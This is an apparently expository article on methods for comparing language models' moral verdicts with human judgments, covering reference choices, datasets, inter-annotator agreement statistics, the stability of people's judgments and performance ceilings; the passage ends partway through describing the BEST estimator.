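# Measuring the Gap Between Model and Human Moral Judgments

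## How model verdicts and human verdicts are compared

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give moral verdicts when asked, and since about 2020 researchers have measured how closely those verdicts match people's. A verdict is a judgment on one case, given either as a label such as "acceptable" or "wrong" or as a rating on a scale. Annotators are the people whose verdicts researchers record as data. They disagree with one another on many everyday cases, so measuring the gap between model and people takes more than counting mismatches.

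Suppose a woman promises to help a friend move house, then cancels on the morning of the move because she slept badly. Of 100 people who read the case, 60 call canceling acceptable and 40 call it wrong. What would a model have to answer to agree with the group?

How well a model's verdict matches human verdicts depends on the human reference, meaning whatever the researcher compares the model with. For example, 60 of 100 people might call an action "acceptable" and 40 might call it "wrong." If the reference is one of those people drawn at random, "acceptable" is the model's best answer, but it will fail to match 40% of the time. If the reference is the majority verdict, "acceptable" matches it. If the reference is the average, with "acceptable" scored as 1 and "wrong" as 0, it equals 0.6, which no single yes-or-no answer can match. If the reference is the whole distribution, the model has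 to answer "acceptable" in about 60 runs out of 100 and "wrong" in the rest.

The residual is the difference between model and human reference that remains on a given measure. It can go from nothing to large without any change in the model. Take two imaginary models, one that answers "acceptable" every time and one that answers "acceptable" on a random 60 runs in 100:

| Human reference | Always "acceptable" | "Acceptable" on 60 runs in 100 |
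|---|---|---|
| One person, drawn at random | matches 60% of the time | matches 52% of the time |
| Majority verdict | matches 100% of the time | matches 60% of the time |
| Average (0.6) | off by 0.4 | off by 0 |
| Distribution (60 to 40) | off by 40 percentage points | off by 0 |

If 60% of people judge an act acceptable and 40% judge it wrong, a model that gives verdicts in the same proportions will agree with a randomly chosen person 52% of the time. That is the chance that both say "acceptable" (0.6 × 0.6) plus the chance that both say "wrong" (0.4 × 0.4). A model that always gives the majority verdict will agree more often, 60% of the time, even though it ignores the minority. The average determines the full distribution for yes-or-no verdicts, but not for ratings. An average of 3 on a five-point scale can come from a hundred threes, or from fifty ones and fifty fives.

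### Getting a verdict out of a model

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one from that distribution. The temperature setting changes these probabilities. At zero, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, the model picks its likeliest token every time. Higher settings give the other tokens a better chance, and a setting of one leaves the model's original probabilities unchanged.

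Most researchers put the case into a prompt and take the verdict from the model's written response. Each run gives one verdict, so researchers who want a distribution have to ask repeatedly. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments on it, then compared the share of "acceptable" answers from the model with the share from people. They tried temperatures of 0 and 1 and reported the results for 1, which were closer to the human judgments.

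Asking a model the same question again often doesn't change its verdict. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) describes a test of five frontier models, each with extended reasoning on and off, on 100 scenarios with three samples per scenario. In each configuration, the yes-or-no verdict varied across the three samples on at most seven scenarios. A model whose answers to a scenario split 60 to 40 would give mixed verdicts across three samples about 72% of the time. Some of the consistency comes from the settings, since the researchers ran the Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models at temperature zero. But the Anthropic and OpenAI models ran at their providers' defaults and were also consistent. So on a contested case, models like these probably behave more like the left-hand column of the table than the right.

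Sampling is unnecessary when the developer exposes the model's token probabilities. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed models two numbered situations and ended the prompt with "Respond with only a number indicating which situation is morally worse." They then read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token and rescaled the pair to sum to one. A single query gives the whole choice probability, which takes many repeated trials to estimate with people. Wasson and colleagues left Claude out because Anthropic does not release token probabilities. They tested Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast between January and April 2026, with reasoning switched off because the first token comes before any deliberation.

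Wasson and colleagues also found that a model's verdicts can change with the order in which it sees the options. They used six sets of situations, in decreasing severity. Each set paired violations of seven moral principles, and each model saw every pair in both orders. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, swapping the order changed the ranking of principles implied by the choices, or changed where the choices failed to form a ranking. Order affects people's verdicts too, and they regard it as unsettled whether it affects models more. The usual remedy is to average over both orders. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over both orders and all severity levels, four of the five models produced a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much as most people rank them. But that ranking matched the results of none of the individual sets. A model's average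 can therefore resemble the human average without describing the model's choices on any particular set of cases.

A model's stage of training also affects the comparison. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which makes it an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, preferred instruction-tuned versions because base models often respond unreliably to conversational prompts. Researchers can instead present the case as a text for the base model to continue and read the probabilities it assigns to the option letters. But *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) warns that this format gives inaccurate results for chat models, which makes it difficult to compare the two kinds fairly.

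It would be worth comparing base models with their further-trained versions on moral verdicts, because further training seems to have drawbacks. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models matched human behaviour better than their further-trained counterparts in almost every pairing. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B strayed further from a target distribution than the base versions did, though the base versions were not reliable either. Neither result is specific to moral verdicts, but both suggest that further-trained models, which are easier to question, may be worse than base models at reproducing a 60-to-40 split in human verdicts.

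### The cases

ETHICS, the best-known collection of short labelled cases, would have excluded the cancelled move because people disagree about it. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released ETHICS in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), with more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. They wanted clear-cut cases, so they had extra workers relabel the examples and discarded those with low agreement. For the longer stories, taken from Reddit, they required at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, also excludes examples on which evaluations split. The four human references nearly coincide on the examples that remain, which makes scoring easy, but the datasets leave out the cases where the choice of reference matters.

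Researchers still use ETHICS, but with more caution about its labels. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected new verdicts on 500 ETHICS items. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item, and the researchers used the majority verdict as a "pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth".

Commenters often disagree on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) gathered 32,766 of these anecdotes with 626,714 judgments and proposed that models should predict the distribution of verdicts rather than the most common one. The median anecdote has only eight votes. One about a man who shut the door on a salesperson before the salesperson could speak has seven, all against the salesperson, but a fair number of people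 in the wider forum could still disagree.

Russo and colleagues built a later dataset from posts made between July and December 2024. Models are trained heavily on Reddit and might recall a thread instead of judging it, so the researchers had a model rewrite each post and kept only the 7.2% that the same model never identified as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments, about 32 per dilemma. They also recorded each dilemma's consensus level, the share of annotators who gave the more common verdict, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.0 and would be 0.6 for the cancelled move.

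Crash dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions across nine factors, including age, number of lives and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The human reference is an average for each factor. For example, the probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for elderly ones, so visitors chose the young roughly three times in four. Takemoto gave the same kind of dilemma to 75 model configurations and measured how far each one's nine averages were from the human averages.

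Psychologists tend to prefer ratings. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) had models and people rate characters in short scenarios on a six-point scale, and compared the mean ratings in each condition. A prompt in *Value Entanglement* (2026) has the model rate actions on a wider scale, from −10 ("very morally wrong") to 10 ("very morally virtuous").

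Each of these collections also samples a particular group, so a residual measures a model's distance from that group's judgments rather than from those of people in general. The ETHICS annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested annotators in India on the everyday-morality cases, their answers matched the labels 93.9% of the time. Reddit commenters and visitors to a website about car crashes chose to take part.

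### Predicting people and judging rightly

People's votes can show whether a model predicts what people judge, but no number of votes can show whether the model's own judgment is right. Lourie and colleagues distinguish descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge, from prescriptive ethics, which concerns what they ought to judge, and place their work in the former.

Visitors to the Moral Machine website strongly preferred to spare the young, but a German government commission on automated driving proposed a rule in 2017 against any distinction by personal features such as age. A model that favours children in a crash therefore agrees with the public but violates the proposed rule, while a model that ignores age does the reverse. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers to expect a backlash if they go against public preferences, but did not conclude that they should follow them.

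The labels for the everyday-morality cases in ETHICS record what crowd workers and forum voters thought, so a high score shows that a model can predict widespread moral judgments. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the task this way, but they also present the cases as a test of normative knowledge, of what should be and not merely what is.

The wording of a prompt determines which question a model answers. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, a colleague, a friend or a relative, then asks one of three questions: is it right to report it, do people report it, or do you report it? It tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. Every model favoured reporting in a median of more than 90% of prompts when asked what is right. The models answered "yes" far less often when asked what people do,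 and less often still as the relationship grew closer. Their answers about what they would do themselves stayed close to their answers about what is right. A researcher who compared model answers to "do you report it?" with human verdicts on "is it right?" would be comparing answers to different questions, and part of the residual would come from the prompt.

Most studies measure how closely model verdicts match human ones. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one elicit verdicts. Fifty-two, or 75%, compare those verdicts with a reference standard, most often crowd-sourced labels or expert opinion. Twenty-eight check whether a model is consistent across similar cases or repeated queries, and only ten assess whether a verdict is reasonable, meaning within acceptable moral bounds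 whether or not it matches a reference.

Snoswell and colleagues think this emphasis is a mistake. They argue that, outside extreme cases, reasonable people disagree about most moral problems of any complexity, so there is no moral ground truth for a benchmark to contain. Combining many people's judgments into one label requires an aggregation rule, but different rules give different labels, and no one can tell from the data which rule is correct. They would rather test whether a model stays within reasonable bounds, gives adequate reasons and treats similar cases alike, and either answer about the cancelled move would presumably pass.

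Their argument counts against treating a crowd's majority verdict as the moral truth, but much less against comparing a model with the crowd, which is all a residual requires. The point about aggregation still applies to that comparison, because a model that always answers "acceptable" matches the majority on the cancelled move but misses the distribution of human verdicts by 40 points.

The two models in the table also show why the size of a residual is hard to interpret. The one that always answers "acceptable" disagrees with 40 of the 100 people, and no model could do better without knowing which person it will be compared with, so that residual comes from disagreement among the people. But its 40-point distance from the distribution is the model's own error, because a closer answer was available. Real datasets mix the two, usually with far fewer than a hundred verdicts per case, and a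 single score does not show how much of the residual comes from each.

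## How far people disagree with each other and with themselves

The simplest measure of disagreement is raw pairwise agreement, the share of annotator pairs whose verdicts on a case match, averaged over the cases. For the cancelled move, which 60 people call acceptable and 40 call wrong, the share is about 52%. An even split would give about 50%, so with yes-or-no verdicts from a large group the measure ranges from about 50% to 100%.

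Some of the matches come from luck. Two annotators who flipped coins would agree on half of their cases, and two who each answered "acceptable" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a coefficient for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance, if each gave verdicts at random but at their own usual rates. It is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

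Suppose two annotators agree on 85% of cases. If each calls half the cases acceptable, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70. If each calls 90% of the cases acceptable, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

| | Each calls half the cases acceptable | Each calls 90% acceptable |
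|---|---|---|
| Both say "acceptable" | 85 cases | 165 cases |
| Both say "wrong" | 85 cases | 5 cases |
| They differ | 30 cases | 30 cases |
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The lower kappa reflects a real weakness in the annotators' agreement about which cases are wrong. In the right-hand column, each annotator calls 20 cases wrong, but only five of these are the same, so when one says "wrong" the other agrees 25% of the time, compared with 85% in the left-hand column.

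Still, many researchers think kappa is too low when one answer dominates. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) reports very low kappas for ratings that bunched at the top of the scale, and attributes them to the bunching rather than to disagreement. A common alternative is the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which sets chance agreement to what it would be if raters used every label equally often. With two labels, PABAK equals twice the raw agreement minus one, so it is 0.70 for both columns of the table. But this makes it a rescaling of raw agreement, so it again includes the chance matches that kappa removes.

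Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for three or more annotators. Observed agreement is again the share of annotator pairs that match, and chance agreement comes from the overall frequency of each label. *NepEMO* (2025), a set of labelled Nepali Reddit posts, calculates observed agreement among three annotators by squaring the number who chose each label, adding the squares, subtracting 3 and dividing by 6. A unanimous case scores (9 − 3) / 6 = 1, and a two-to-one split scores (4 + 1 − 3) / 6 = 1/3 because only one of the three pairs agrees.

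Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), which collected moral annotations from people with different backgrounds, used alpha because it works even when each person has judged only some of the cases. Alpha can also treat ratings of 3 and 4 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

### Agreement on moral material

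DailyDilemmas is a collection of everyday dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should report a colleague and close friend for bullying students or stay silent. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) adapted 100 of them for *Moral Safety in LLMs* and had three annotators choose an action in each. The three pairs of annotators agreed on 65%, 65% and 68% of the dilemmas, which implies that all three chose the same action in 49 of the 100. Fleiss' kappa was 0.32.

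The same annotators also marked which option would be better for a person in the story, such as the bullying friend, regardless of which was morally better. On that question, pairs of annotators agreed 94% to 98% of the time, kappa was 0.92, and all three agreed on 94 dilemmas. So careless reading can't explain much of the disagreement about what to do. But three annotators are very few, and another three might have disagreed on different dilemmas.

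Larger collections exist for a related task, in which annotators mark the moral concerns a text expresses. The categories come from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The annotators judge what the writer conveys, not whether an act is wrong, so their disagreements are only indirect evidence about moral verdicts.

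Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, had trained students label 35,108 tweets. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, did the same for 16,123 Reddit comments. Both found mostly low kappas, blamed the rarity of moral language, and reported much higher agreement after adjusting for it. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, give the adjusted figures (PABAK) for both collections, along with those for a set of news passages labelled by 654 crowd workers:

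| Concern | Reddit comments | Tweets | News passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Loyalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Purity | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Any of the five | 0.38 | 0.34 | not meaningful |

The high figures should be read with some caution. The 0.83 for purity on Reddit corresponds to raw agreement of about 92%, but a majority of annotators marked purity on only 323 comments, 2% of the total, and annotators who never used the label would have agreed perfectly. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the tweets and found noticeably less agreement on authority, loyalty and purity than on care and fairness. The order is reversed in the Reddit column, probably because the adjustment raises the figures for the rarest labels the most.

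The bottom row is more informative, since moral language of any kind is much more common than language about purity. Its figures correspond to raw agreement of 67% on the tweets and 69% on the Reddit comments, about the same as on DailyDilemmas. (For the news passages the data record only positive labels, so agreement there is automatic.)

Training and selection also raise agreement. Trager and colleagues trained 27 students for two months, then kept five for most of the work, partly because those five agreed well with others. The crowd workers who labelled the news passages agreed much less, although they also read different material.

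### Why easy and contested cases differ so much

Agreement can go from near-perfect to a coin toss within a single task. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Here are two of the pairs from their larger study:

| | Easy pair: A | Easy pair: B | Hard pair: A | Hard pair: B |
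|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | normal | overweight | underweight | obese |
| Share of choices | 99.2% | 0.8% | 52.9% | 47.1% |

The patients differ on all five features in both pairs, so the number of things to consider is the same. In the easy pair, nearly every feature favours Patient A. Someone who cares mostly about dependents and someone who cares mostly about years of life will choose the same patient, so their choices won't reveal that their values differ. In the hard pair, those two people will probably choose differently.

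The level of agreement in a dataset therefore depends heavily on which cases it includes. If half the cases were like the easy pair and half like the hard pair, raw agreement would be about 74%, which is too low for the easy half and too high for the hard half. ETHICS leaves out examples on which people disagreed, so high agreement on the remaining examples is weak evidence of moral agreement in general.

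Agreement depends on wording as well as on the balance of considerations. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) reports high kappas on about half of the topics in its collection of posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, and lower ones on the rest. It attributes the high values to explicitly moral content, and the low ones to ambiguous posts and to annotators understanding them differently.

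### The same person, asked again

People also disagree with their own earlier answers. In *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?* (2023), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people more than once about sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save more. According to a summary by Boerstler and colleagues, 8% to 20% of participants switched between "should" and "should not".

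Boerstler and colleagues tested whether choices between two patients are more stable. They asked participants to make 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated six of the pairs throughout. To stop participants from recognising a repeated pair, they swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of the features. They also dropped any session in which a participant failed an attention check. In the larger of their two studies, 52 of the 82 people they recruited gave enough answers for the analysis.

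The study measures stability as the percentage of times a person made their more frequent choice, so it can't fall below 50%. Stability averaged between 99.0% and 99.6% on the three easy pairs, but between 85.8% and 87.9% on the three hard ones. Only five of the 52 participants made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 8% to 20% for sacrificial dilemmas. A person who makes their usual choice 86% of the time departs from it 14% of the time, but two of their answers to the same question will differ about 24% of the time, because either one could be the exception. Counting reversals between two answers therefore gives a larger number than counting departures from the usual answer, even if the people are equally consistent.

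*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version with eight features per patient and up to five sessions. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. They departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Both studies lost many participants. If those who dropped out were less careful than those who stayed, ordinary survey respondents are less stable than these figures suggest.

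Hurry doesn't seem to be the main reason participants changed their choices. On the hard pair in the table, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then added up the weights to score each patient. Participants were less consistent when their scores for the two patients were close, and the rank correlation between the gap in scores and stability on the hard pairs was 0.54. Someone who sees two patients as nearly tied may choose differently on different days without any change in what they value.

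In a further analysis, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each participant's choices and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models from different sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. The researchers found the small difference surprising, but the comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others. Each within-person model used one session of data, while each between-person model used all of a participant's sessions, so chance errors lowered the within-person figure more. Even an artificial participant that always followed a fixed rule agreed with itself on only 88.6% of pairs.

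### Slips, ambiguous cases and differences of value

People can disagree about the cancelled move for at least three reasons. Someone may press the wrong button or skip a line, which is a slip. Someone may fill in missing facts differently, because "slept badly" could mean a restless night or a state in which lifting furniture is dangerous. And two people who picture exactly the same events may still differ over how much a promise should cost before one can break it. The same "wrong" or "acceptable" can come from any of these, so a single round of verdicts doesn't separate them. Other study designs can, at least in part:

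| Source of disagreement | Ask the same person again | Add the missing detail | Collect many verdicts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The answer often changes | Little effect | No pattern across cases |
| Case with two readings | The answer changes only if the reading does | People move closer together | A pattern only if the person tends to read cases one way |
| Difference of value | The answer stays the same | People still disagree | The person's past verdicts help predict new ones |

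Repeating a question is best for detecting slips. In a related design, researchers ask the same person about the same case in different words. Most studies of moral framing have given each wording to a separate group, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that this cannot show how much wording affects people. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another call an act acceptable. The group averages would be the same whether 10% of people would change their answer between wordings, all in one direction, or 30% would change one way and 20% the other.

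Shafiei and colleagues provide a small test of whether added detail reduces disagreement. Annotators chose an action from the dilemma alone, then chose again after reading the consequences of each option. For the bullying colleague, silence lets the bullying get worse and leads to the teacher losing the job, while reporting it ends the friendship. Across all 100 dilemmas, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.36, and the number with unanimous choices rose from 49 to 52. Uncertainty about the consequences therefore explains little of this disagreement. But having already chosen once may have discouraged the annotators from changing their answers, and the added text may have left other ambiguities in place.

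Ren and colleagues used many labels from each of 23 annotators to train BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which moral concerns a tweet expresses. One version used only the text, while another also learned how each annotator tends to respond to what a tweet contains. On tweets the model had not seen, the annotator information raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives weight to rare labels, from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100. Annotators' slips are unpredictable, so they can't account for an improvement like this.

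The predictable part may not reflect a difference in moral values. An intermediate version learned only how readily each annotator uses each label, and that alone raised the score to 66.8. Some annotators may need clearer wording before they mark a tweet as moral. The annotators also labelled sets of tweets that only partly overlapped, so what looks like a personal habit may partly reflect the topics a person received. Knowing the annotator helped most on authority, loyalty and purity, which is more suggestive of a difference in values. Earlier psychological research had found that people across the political spectrum endorse care and fairness, while fewer people endorse the other three.

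### What divides people on the hard kidney pair

The hard kidney pair allows a rough estimate of how much each source contributes. Participants chose Patient A 52.9% of the time, so two answers from different people would differ about half the time (2 × 0.529 × 0.471 ≈ 0.50). If people had chosen at random, two answers from the same person would differ just as often.

One person's repeated answers differ much less often than two people's answers do. Average stability on this pair was 86.4%, with a standard deviation of 14.4 percentage points across participants. Someone who makes their usual choice with probability *s* gives two different answers with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). Averaged over participants, this is 2 × (0.864 − 0.864² − 0.144²), or about 19%. So about 19 of the 50 points of disagreement between people come from individuals' own inconsistency. The other 31 come from people who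 consistently lean towards different patients, or lean with different strength.

Slips account for only a small part of the 19 points. On the easy pairs, where an unusual answer is almost certainly a mistake, participants gave one at most 1% of the time. At that rate, two answers would differ about 2% of the time. Slips may be more common on hard pairs, but they are unlikely to be common enough to explain the rest. Most of it seems to come from people wavering between options they find nearly equal, which doesn't fit neatly under slips, ambiguity or lasting differences of value.

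Some of the 31 points of steady disagreement could come from ambiguity, although they look like differences in values. One participant might take "obese" to mean that the transplant is riskier, while another takes it to mean that the patient was careless, and both might keep those readings for two weeks. Telling everyone that weight would not affect the operation and then asking again would help settle this, but Boerstler and colleagues did not try it. Two weeks is also a short period for judging whether a disagreement is lasting.

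### Noise to remove or information to keep

One view is that disagreement is mostly noise around a correct label. Majority voting is based on this view, and Skorski and Landowska use a more elaborate method that is too. They assume that each text has one true label and that each annotator has a personal pattern of errors, then estimate the labels and the error patterns together. Annotators whose answers usually match the estimated labels get more weight. This makes sense when disagreements are slips, and it works better than a plain majority vote when some annotators are careless.

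But the method treats every lasting difference between annotators as an error. Skorski and Landowska conclude that the average annotator missed 52.7% of the moral content in the texts. If some annotators have a stricter standard for what counts as moral language, the method counts them as missing content that they judged not to be moral. The figure therefore depends on the assumption that each text has a true label.

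Hoover and colleagues, by contrast, warn that pushing annotators to agree can artificially inflate agreement and suppress "the natural variability of moral sentiment", so they told annotators to aim for consistency without neglecting their own judgment. Trager and colleagues repeat the warning, although they also chose their main annotators partly for agreement. Ren and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should model individuals instead of merging them. But in their own results, the version of BERT that best predicted individual annotators did worse than the plain version at predicting merged labels, partly because it had to predict how people would label tweets unlike any they had seen.

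Each view seems right about a different kind of disagreement. Correcting a slip brings the data closer to what the person thinks, but outvoting someone who has a different view of promises removes a view that people hold. If a case is ambiguous, rewriting it would be better than correcting or outvoting the answers. On the hard kidney pair, a majority label of "Patient A" would discard the other 47% of choices, and slips could explain only a few of those 47 percentage points.

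A change of mind is harder to classify. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Their choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. Boerstler and colleagues point out that most researchers who survey moral preferences ask each question only once. Data from these surveys can show how much people disagree, which limits how well any model could predict their answers, but not how much of that disagreement would remain if people answered again.

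## The best score that human disagreement allows

Because people disagree, even the best possible predictor of human verdicts would often fail to match a particular person's. To calculate how often, researchers imagine an oracle, a predictor that is given the share of people who choose each verdict on a case, but not any individual annotator's answer. On the cancelled move, 60% of people say "acceptable", so the oracle answers "acceptable" and matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. Its score over a set of cases is the ceiling for models. Lourie and colleagues compare the oracle to infinitely many people answering together, since only a group that large would reveal the exact shares.

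### A worked example

Suppose each annotator independently gives the more common verdict with probability 0.8 on every case. Two annotators agree when both give the more common verdict (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both give the other one (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which happens 68% of the time. The oracle always gives the more common verdict, so it agrees with any given annotator 80% of the time.

Many datasets record the majority verdict of a small panel, which sometimes differs from the verdict most people would give. If 80% of people would give one verdict and 20% the other, an oracle that always gives the more common verdict matches the majority of a three-person panel 89.6% of the time. This is the chance that all three panelists give that verdict (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two do (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). A new annotator matches the panel's majority about 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104).

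| Human reference | New annotator | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 68% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 74% | 89.6% |
| Majority of eleven | 79% | 98.8% |

As the panel grows, the oracle's score approaches 100%, but the new annotator's score never passes 80%, because they still give the less common verdict one time in five.

A model can therefore score above human agreement and still fall short of the ceiling. A model that gives the more common verdict on 90% of cases matches a single annotator 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), compared with 68% for another annotator and 80% for the oracle. Anyone who took 68% for the ceiling would conclude that the model could not improve, although it still gives the less common verdict on 10% of cases.

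A model can beat the annotators in this way without having better moral judgment, because it only has to give the popular answer, while each annotator's verdicts include mistakes and personal views that the next annotator doesn't share. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) propose describing a model by its rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined judgment predicts a new annotator as well as the model does. The model above has a rater equivalence of about three, since a majority of three also matches a new annotator about 74% of the time. A majority of five would match 77% of the time, and no finite panel would do as well as the oracle.

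### The belief that agreement is the ceiling

Many researchers still treat agreement between annotators as an upper limit on model performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this claim in journal articles and university lectures, and tested it with simulations. In the simplest simulation, two annotators answered "yes" or "no" at random, using a shared rule that set the probability of "yes" for each case. Each labelled half of 1,000 training cases, and a simple statistical model learned from the labels. On 100 new cases, the annotators' agreement with each other had an average F1 score of 0.58, while the model's agreement with them averaged 0.67.

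The model's lead grew when the annotators had different thresholds for saying "yes", because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. The lead shrank when the annotators used information that the model lacked. In 8 of the 54 combinations of settings, the annotators agreed with each other more than the model agreed with them. A good model will therefore often agree with annotators more than they agree with each other.

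The confusion persists in recent work. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) calls the agreement among four people who scored 168 images "a human ceiling". Pairs of them gave the same score 57.6% of the time, while an automatic judge matched their majority score 67.9% of the time. Part of that lead comes from comparing the judge with a majority, since a person would also agree with a majority more often than with one annotator (74% instead of 68% in the worked example). It is fairer to compare the judge with individual annotators. On a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement, the judge scored 0.53 to 0.58 against each annotator, and the annotators averaged 0.53 against each other. The judge therefore did about as well as another person would, but the true ceiling could be well above both.

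### Why agreement alone does not give the ceiling

Every case in the worked example splits 80 to 20, so the ceiling can be calculated from the agreement alone. Real cases split in different proportions. For these, the ceiling for predicting single verdicts is the average of the cases' true consensus levels, and datasets with the same agreement can have different ceilings.

The everyday dilemmas of Shafiei and colleagues show the problem. Pairs of their annotators agreed on about 66% of the dilemmas, and all three agreed on 49 of the 100. At least three very different patterns among the wider public would produce almost exactly those results:

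| How people in general divide | Two agree | All three agree | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dilemma splits about 78 to 22 | 66% | 49% | 78% |
| All splits are equally common | 67% | 50% | 75% |
| 32% of dilemmas are unanimous, the rest split 50 to 50 | 66% | 49% | 66% |

In the last row, the ceiling equals human agreement. With yes-or-no verdicts, this happens only if every dilemma is either unanimous or evenly split. A model that matched single annotators on 70% of these dilemmas would be above the ceiling in the last row but eight points below it in the first. Adding more dilemmas with only three verdicts each would not show which row is true, but collecting more verdicts per dilemma would. Thirty people would split roughly 15 to 15 on many dilemmas if the last row were true, but only rarely if the first were.

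### Estimating the ceiling from a few verdicts

Treating the recorded shares as the true ones makes the ceiling too high, because three people can easily agree on a case that divides the public. In the middle row of the table, half of the dilemmas would have a recorded consensus of 100% and half would have 67%, for an average of 83% instead of the true 75%.

Lourie and colleagues designed an estimator to correct for this when they built Scruples. They named it BEST, for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus, and it works in five steps:

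1. Count the verdicts on each case, and treat the counts as random draws from the true shares. In symbols, Yᵢ ~ Multinomial(pᵢ, Nᵢ), where Yᵢ holds the counts for case *i*, pᵢ the true shares and Nᵢ the number of annotators.
2. Assume that the true shares vary from case to case according to a Dirichlet distribution, pᵢ ~ Dirichlet(α). The vector α has one number per verdict and determines whether most cases are nearly unanimous, evenly divided or somewhere between. Choose the α that makes all the recorded counts most probable.
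3. For each case, add the counts to α. The result, Dirichlet(α + Yᵢ), says how plausible each possible set of true shares is, given the verdicts on that case and the pattern across the others.
4. Draw one plausible set of shares for each case, let the oracle predict from it, and score the prediction against the recorded verdicts.
5. Repeat the draw 2,000 to 10,000 times and average the scores.

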